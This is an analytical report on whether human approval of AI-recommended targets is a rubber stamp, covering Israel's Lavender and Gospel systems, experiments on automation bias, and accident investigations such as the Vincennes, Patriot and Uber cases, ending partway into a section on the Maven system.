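# Human approval as a rubber stamp in automated targeting

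## What Israeli officers said about approving Lavender's targets

Several armies now use software to recommend targets. Israel has done so in Gaza since the war there began in October 2023, and the United States has done so with a system called Maven in its 2026 war against Iran. Both governments maintain that humans still make the decision to use force. Critics say the human approval is often a rubber stamp, given by someone who was in no position to refuse.

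A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, described how the Israeli army selects and approves targets. Software searches a pool of intercepted messages, phone data and aerial images, and proposes a building or a person. An intelligence analyst vets the proposal. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validate it, and it enters the "target bank", the army's standing list of what it may strike. Before an attack, officers estimate how many civilians it would kill, and a commander decides whether to go ahead. Soldiers call the whole sequence, from finding a target to assessing the damage, the "kill chain".

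A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or scores, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervisor stops it. Israel's targeting software has a human in the loop, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* states that the army was not relying on fully autonomous weapons.

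Nominal control is formal human approval without the time, information or authority needed to reject the machine's recommendation. Advocates of "meaningful human control" over weapons want to rule it out. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Either problem can occur without the other, because a reviewer with plenty of time may still trust the machine too much, and a reviewer who distrusts it may have orders to approve.

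### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other fixed sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the eleven-day war of May 2021 the machine produced 100 a day. These figures somewhat overstate the software's effect, because they compare quiet years with a war and because the army had meanwhile built a targeting division with hundreds of staff, but the increase is still enormous.

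+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew site Local Call, reported Kochavi's figures alongside interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One former officer, whose phrase became the title, said the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality". The officer said a person would look at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Someone who had worked in the targeting division said they followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and were judged by how many targets they produced.

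Lavender is software that proposes people as targets. Yuval Abraham revealed it in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and used such systems first-hand. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that engineers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it identified characteristics those members shared, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched. The Post later reported that belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number.

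Lavender gives people scores, and someone must choose the threshold at which a person becomes a target. According to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. B. said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked at a lower threshold. When the definition was broad, the system marked police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data science team said one reason was that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

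The best-known error figure for Lavender, about 10%, comes from the army's own check. Some two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged that the software had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then authorised its sweeping use. A writer for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, inferred that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified, which is consistent with a 10% error rate among 37,000 names. But the sample measured accuracy only at the threshold in force when the staff drew it. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so the error rate was probably higher than 10% among the names added when the army lowered it on slow days.

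### Twenty seconds

The officers told Abraham that in earlier wars the army put only senior commanders on the list of people it would bomb in their homes. An officer built the case for each one by cross-checking the evidence of the person's role, finding the address and contact details, and establishing when the person was home. After October 7 the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The list grew from dozens of names to tens of thousands, and the army stopped using the old procedure for junior members.

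Several of the sources said that officers instead checked only that the person was male. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so if a woman was on the list, the machine had probably made a mistake. B. said that listening to a voice was enough. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, officers received permission to bomb, subject to an examination of the expected civilian deaths.

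Checking that a target is male can catch only the cases where Lavender has marked a woman. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would not catch these.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., describing his own practice. Several sources supported the account of what the check involved, but only B. said how long it took. Three weeks later, however, +972 Magazine itself wrote that "intelligence officers", in the plural, had admitted to spending 20 seconds on each strike. B. was also timing just one step of the process. He said he needed no more than 20 seconds to do what the procedure required, not that anyone had limited him to that.

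### The army's reply and the Washington Post's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in its reply to the Guardian, which published the same officers' testimony. The IDF said it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case.

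The first part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. Such a system makes predictions, whatever the software is called. He also insisted that humans make the decisions, which is still the army's position. The second part of the denial concerns what the directives require. The officers said that the requirement itself had been lifted for junior targets, which is a stronger claim than saying that it was not followed.

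The Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, who described a less uniform process than B. did. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender, which could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support it, but the army cut that to one when the war began. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. One person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

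Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) draw a firmer conclusion from this investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets take advice from algorithms. In a footnote, they call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Citing the Post, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

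The Post's article supports the second claim much better than the first. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, so the range counts against the idea that every review took seconds. But the range covers vetting that analysts were required to do, for buildings as well as people, and the article also reports that some soldiers skipped this work and that a target's being male was sometimes enough corroboration. That last detail, which a source gave to the Post, is also the core of the story B. told a different outlet. Together, the two investigations suggest that review varied greatly by unit, by week and by the target's rank, and that for some junior targets there was almost none. If Kahn and colleagues mean only that no rule gave operators a few seconds to decide, they may well be right, though B. never claimed there was such a rule.

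Officers higher up might still have caught errors that an analyst missed. *Expedient or Reckless?*, a 2024 essay on the law blog Opinio Juris, treats whether anyone does a second round of analysis after the machine's as the central question. According to the Post, reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so an officer further up could not know which ones needed closer review. The assessment of civilian harm also relied on software. For a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one soldier's unit estimated occupancy by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and dividing by the number of people thought to live in the district. A result of 25% or less showed green, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method did not count phones that were switched off or children without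 phones.

### Whether volume forced short reviews

The usual explanation for 20-second reviews is that the machine produced more names than people could handle. The figures allow a rough test. Suppose that 100 reviewers were on duty at every hour, which is what 300 soldiers in three shifts would supply if all of them reviewed names and did nothing else. To go through the whole list of 37,000 would then take:

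| Time per name | Total work | With 100 reviewers always on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | about 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 days |

A five-hour review of every name on the list was not feasible because it would have taken 77 days, longer than the period from October 7 to the first ceasefire, on November 24. But the staff could have spent much more than 20 seconds on each name. In two weeks they could have given each one about 54 minutes, and a quarter of them could have checked every name for three minutes each in about three days.

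The army also needed to review only the people it was about to attack, not everyone on Lavender's list. +972 Magazine reported that the army, by its own count, struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. Even if every target had been a person from Lavender's list, a hundred reviewers on duty around the clock would have had more than five hours for each. Many of the targets were buildings or rocket launchers.

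Real staffing was surely messier than this, because reviewers had other duties, some lacked training, and work came in surges. A target who comes home at night may leave again, which is a reason to hurry the last step but a weaker reason to hurry the identification. The officers told Abraham that they loaded names into tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", and waited for an alert that the person had entered the family home. Someone could have checked the identification during that wait. B.'s own working day also suggests there was time to check, since even 90 targets at 20 seconds each take only half an hour.

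So volume alone does not explain the 20-second approvals. B. also described pressure from superiors, who shouted for more targets whenever the supply ran low. Another source, who defended the practice, said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time needed for checking.

### Too much trust, or no check to make

"Rubber stamp" can describe a reviewer who trusts the machine too much or one whose commanders have removed the check. The approval looks the same in both cases, but the remedies have little in common. Training and better displays might help an over-trusting reviewer, but not one whose instructions are to confirm that the target is a man.

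Some of the testimony suggests over-trust. B. said that the system had proven itself, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Most of the testimony, though, describes officers following a procedure. The sources said that once the sample check had put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, the army asked them to treat its output more or less as an order, with no requirement to look at the raw intelligence or ask why a name had been selected. The Post reported that an analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction. The officers knew the error rate, and one source described the protocol as going ahead without certainty because statistically the result was fine.

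The commanders may themselves have trusted the software too much, by relying on one sample to judge a list that kept changing. But the source who defended the practice described deliberately accepting mistaken attacks and civilian deaths to save his officers' time. He was deciding how much risk to other people was acceptable, and a more accurate view of the software would not have changed his decision.

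This is close to what Kahn and colleagues mean by accepted confidence levels. They attribute harmful reliance on such systems mainly to human error, except where standard procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without critical thought. By the officers' account, Lavender was used this way against junior targets. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reached a similar view, though he was more sympathetic to the army. In The National (2024), he warned against jumping to conclusions about the software and said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning.

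Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If the rules were the problem, this could explain why the army kept a human step at all, because approving each name would support that appearance even if the approver had nothing to examine. The argument fits the testimony about junior targets better than it fits the reviews that took hours.

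### What unnamed witnesses can establish

Nearly all of this rests on anonymous sources, who have good reason to withhold their names because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Their evidence is strongest on what the procedure was. Several people described the male-only check to +972, one described it to the Post, and B. was admitting his own part in it. Some of the background is on the record, in Kochavi's interview and the Tel Aviv lecture. Readers cannot tell whether the same person spoke to more than one newsroom.

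This testimony cannot show how common the practice was. No one has said what share of the 37,000 people received 20 seconds of review or an hour, or how many of them the army then killed. The witnesses also disagree about timing. One of Abraham's sources said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. Others said that permission to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale came about two weeks in, and that the tracking of everyone on them began some weeks later. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. The most useful records would show how long reviewers kept each file open and how many names they refused.

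In September 2026, the Israeli-made documentary *NAZA* presented conversations with 24 military and intelligence whistleblowers whose identities were protected, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). That is four times the number behind the Lavender article, although some may be the same people. The army rejected the testimonies and complained that the filmmakers had not shown it the film. It told The Jerusalem Post that highly trained human operatives, not AI, make the targeting decisions. In a public account last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF (2024) still describes its data tools, including the Gospel, as support for intelligence analysts.

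## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

The Israeli army defends its targeting software by assuming that a trained person who looks at a recommendation can tell whether it is good. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, mostly on pilots, doctors and students, building on older theory.

Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers who automate a process usually leave the operator to watch the automatic system for faults and take over when one occurs. Studies going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when the process is already behaving strangely. A more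 reliable system gives the operator less practice, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Later work found that people can also learn a machine's errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had received biased AI advice kept making the AI's errors after the researchers removed it.

Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions applies more directly to targeting. An organisation installs a computer to make decisions because the computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The person checking it therefore cannot retrace each decision as it is made, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is unclear what the person should judge by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An analyst who sees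 that Lavender has given a man a high score is in much the same position, unless the analyst examines the intelligence behind the score.

The point about attention fits Lavender less well. Bainbridge's operator watches for a rare fault, whereas about one in ten Lavender names was wrong in the army's own sample. Unlike an operator managing a chemical reaction, someone reviewing a target can also delay the decision until they have read the file.

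### Errors that come with the aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they responded to gauges and points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and it gave six wrong instructions.

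The students with the aid made more omission errors, which means missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. They missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without the aid missed 3% of the same events. All but one of the aided students also made commission errors, which means following wrong automated advice. As a group, they followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map in front of them showed the right answer.

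The aid still raised the overall share of correct responses from about 84% to 89%. But more than half of the aided group's mistakes were on the 12 events where the aid was wrong. The aided students did worst on the machine's mistakes, which are what an army adds a human approver to catch.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that warning reviewers about a system's error rate will not be enough.

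Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described a simulator test in which the cockpit computer falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there, so an officer's sincere memory of checking the evidence is weak proof that he did.

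In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to omission or commission errors, nor did telling students that they must verify every instruction or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors a little. They followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The teaching did not reduce omission errors. This modestly supports rules like the EU's duty to warn overseers about automation bias. The result for the second crew member is a reason for caution about chains of approval, although both crew members watched the same screen, and a second officer with separate evidence might do better.

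### Why a better aid can make a worse checker

Experiments have repeatedly found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Lyell and Coiera (2017) drew this conclusion from a review of the research in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. People probably stop checking a very accurate aid because they almost never find an error.

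A better aid can still reduce the total number of mistakes, even if people check it less carefully. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the reviewer catches five, so five mistakes get through. A better aid is wrong in only two cases out of 100, but the reviewer has stopped looking and catches neither. Fewer mistakes get through, but the human check no longer prevents any of them. If the aid's accuracy later falls, the reviewer is unlikely to notice. An army runs this risk if it relaxes its checks after a good sample result and then lowers the threshold for new targets.

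Lyell and Coiera also questioned the usual view that automation bias comes from doing too many things at once. They found it in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, and suggested reducing the mental load of the decision. But the evidence on load is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment on software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected the number of automation bias errors. Lyell and Coiera also warned in their review that few studies had tested the bias for statistical significance against a group working without the aid.

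### West Point cadets and a simulated drone strike

Kahn and colleagues describe their West Point study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets had either 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then saw advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

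The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
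| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The rates in the top row are low because the total includes trials in which the AI was right and gave no wrong advice to follow. Leaving those trials out roughly doubles the rates. The second row also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and participants' knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the third row that algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice, was much more common than automation bias. That reading is doubtful, because the row counts everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, and it seems to include people who were already right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials. The analysis has 516, so it can hardly have left out the trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

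The second row understates persuasion for the same reason. People who were already wrong could not switch to the AI's answer if it was the same as theirs. Wrong advice must have persuaded more than 8.3% of the cadets and more than 18.2% of the civilians who started with the right answer.

The cadets still did better than the civilians. They changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an algorithm than for a human analyst, so the danger on this task was taking bad advice from either source.

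Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain their advantage but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, and guessing would give 50%, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, and they did not face combat, fatigue or a commander. The design could not test omission errors.

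Other volunteers deferred to machine advice far more often in a simulated drone war. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had been. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but its advice was in fact random.

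When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it ended below the 50% expected from guessing. A humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. People who reversed their answers had initially been less confident, and those who thought the robot intelligent were more likely to reverse theirs. People were somewhat less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

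The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was better informed than they were. If it had been, changing an uncertain answer when it disagreed would have been reasonable. In the online experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves, although they had not been shown any results. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar effect in a task where people had to pick out a terrorist. Nobody chose person C without advice, but 35% did after learning that an AI had.

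The gap between the West Point and drone figures is smaller than it looks, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while the West Point rates also include cases in which the AI and the participant agreed. The tasks also differed. A cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide, but a participant in the drone experiment had only a fading memory of a symbol. This matters for targeting because a reviewer who can check a recommendation against something else has a reason to reject it, while one with only a hunch will often give way. Officers reviewing Lavender's junior targets checked only that the target was male, which gave them little more than a hunch to go on. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they did not test soldiers.

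### Doctors given wrong advice

The best-studied civilian parallel is medicine, where doctors also receive a machine's judgement about a particular person and then make the decision themselves. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion*, a later review, reports that the first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

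Recent experiments with language models show the same weakness, though its size depends heavily on how the advice is presented. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, by then an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did so in 63% to 80% of cases, apparently because the list made the top answer more convincing.

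Some of those radiologists might have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided. The rates also rest on few cases, since the model made four to seven mistakes in each format. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare wrong advice with no advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were alone. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* likewise found automation bias among physicians who used a language model.

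The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-rhythm readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an earlier randomised study found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning on written cases, even though the model did well on its own. This could be algorithm aversion, or the physicians may not have known how to use the tool. Either way, human reviewers can miss good advice as well as accept bad advice, and making them more suspicious will not necessarily make them more accurate.

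### Explanations and the order of judgement

Showing reviewers the reasons for a machine's advice mostly does not help them reject bad advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with almost 20,000 participants in total. It concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve their decisions. In one study, heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because they looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Complicated explanations added to people's mental load, and very simple ones made people worse at spotting errors.

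Spitzer and colleagues found an exception. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the gain came from the model being right somewhat more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage over the other formats remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still agreed with 30% of the wrong diagnoses, about as many as those who saw no reasoning.

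Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the advice has better support. In one of the experiments in Romeo and Conti's review, Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, by making them decide first, wait for the advice or request it. These designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, though people liked and trusted them less. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

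Deciding before seeing the advice does not guarantee good judgement, however. Everyone in the West Point and drone experiments decided first, and the drone participants still gave way to the machine most of the time. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who judged first sometimes became stubborn when the AI disagreed, or complacent after it had agreed with them. A first judgement also takes time. Cao and colleagues found that people who had longer to look at a problem before seeing the advice trusted their own view more, while those who had to decide quickly after seeing it relied more on the AI. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each name, as B. did, has little time to form his own view.

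Kupfer and colleagues found that people choosing job candidates checked less when a dashboard condensed the data into summary scores, although their decisions did not get worse. Telling them that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their personal responsibility did not.

Romeo and Conti also report results that fit automation bias less well. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed an algorithm's low scores more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. The participants deferred selectively, accepting the algorithm's advice when it matched a stereotype. In a war, a reviewer who already suspects most men in an area may accept a wrongly flagged name for the same reason, even if the reviewer distrusts software.

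### A reviewer under orders

Participants in these experiments were free to reject the machine's advice. None had a quota of targets, a superior demanding more, or an instruction to treat the machine's output as an order. They still accepted wrong advice in a substantial share of cases, often when they had the information to reject it. People without that authority or information are unlikely to do better. The experiments don't measure how much worse they would do, and error rates from students in a simulator don't carry over to a targeting centre.

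Telling an officer that he is personally responsible would not necessarily make him check either. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, focuses more on the organisation, warning that automation bias is more likely when an organisation's policies for using a system do not match its goals.

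Kahn and colleagues distinguish operators' bias from procedures that demand too much trust in an algorithm, and suggest testing the effect of such procedures with teams in a laboratory. Such an experiment could give some reviewers an impatient superior and test whether they reject fewer of the algorithm's wrong names than other reviewers do.

An army could learn more by putting known mistakes into its real review queue, withdrawing them before any strike, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Bainbridge thought adding artificial failures was a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. That loss of trust might be acceptable for an army whose reviewers almost never reject a name.

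## What investigations of accidents and strikes found

Investigators of fatal accidents and strikes can often recover what the machine displayed, what its operators did and how much time they had. Unlike experimenters, who can make a machine fail on purpose and count who notices, they study only cases that ended badly. Their findings are therefore weak evidence of how often human checks fail, but much better evidence of how they fail.

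### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines radar tracking with control of the ship's missiles. Aegis measured the airliner's position, speed and altitude and received its transponder signals, but it could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, so the crew had to identify the plane. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's 1988 inquiry for the Navy supports neither of two opposite stories that circulate about the system: that it identified an airliner and the crew overruled it, or that it labelled the plane an F-14 and the crew believed it.

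Fogarty found that the ship's recordings showed a plane climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But one sailor reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s, probably because his equipment was still set to the range of Bandar Abbas and picked up a military aircraft there. Others called out that the plane was descending. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he acted on what his crew told him. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

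The display made the mistake easier to make because the large screens showed where an aircraft was but not whether it was climbing. To work that out, a sailor had to read altitude figures off a smaller display and compare them from memory. Officers who reviewed the inquiry recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Still, the machine's data was largely correct, and people were the main source of error. A second officer listening to the same shouted reports would probably have reached the same conclusion as the captain, while someone reading the altitude figures might not have.

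### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot air defence crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's computer classifies approaching objects and can fire at them automatically. On March 23, an American battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were the target. The plane's identification transponder was probably not working, and the battery received no friendly reply. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. The board also blamed classification rules that covered anti-radiation missiles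 worldwide rather than only the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

It is doubtful that anyone decided to fire on the F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes how the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer supervising the system as a human on the loop ordered the launchers brought from standby to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, that order removed the last obstacle to an attack, and the Patriot fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

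A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole Patriot system. It reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. That created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny error rate could cause a few deaths. The task force also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

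John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot's development and studied its crews after the shootdowns, concluded that more control would not have been enough. He found that the army had treated automation as a reason to train people less. Crews practised fixed drills and learned little about when the computer was likely to be wrong. Bainbridge had warned of the same neglect in industrial plants. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and a minute to do so, but lacked the information and expertise to see why they should.

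### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

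| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg but did not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised an imminent collision, and a programmed one-second delay began |
| About 1 second | The driver looked back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow |

In between, the software classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms.

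Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

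Unlike the Patriot crew, Vasquez had good independent evidence, because she could look through the windscreen. But to use it she had to watch the road for hours while almost nothing went wrong, which people do badly. Uber kept a person in the car but did not make sure that she was checking anything. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to make up for a lapse in attention.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

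On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The United States was attacking a Revolutionary Guard base next door.

American officers planned the opening strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. The system is named after Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by training software to find objects in drone footage.

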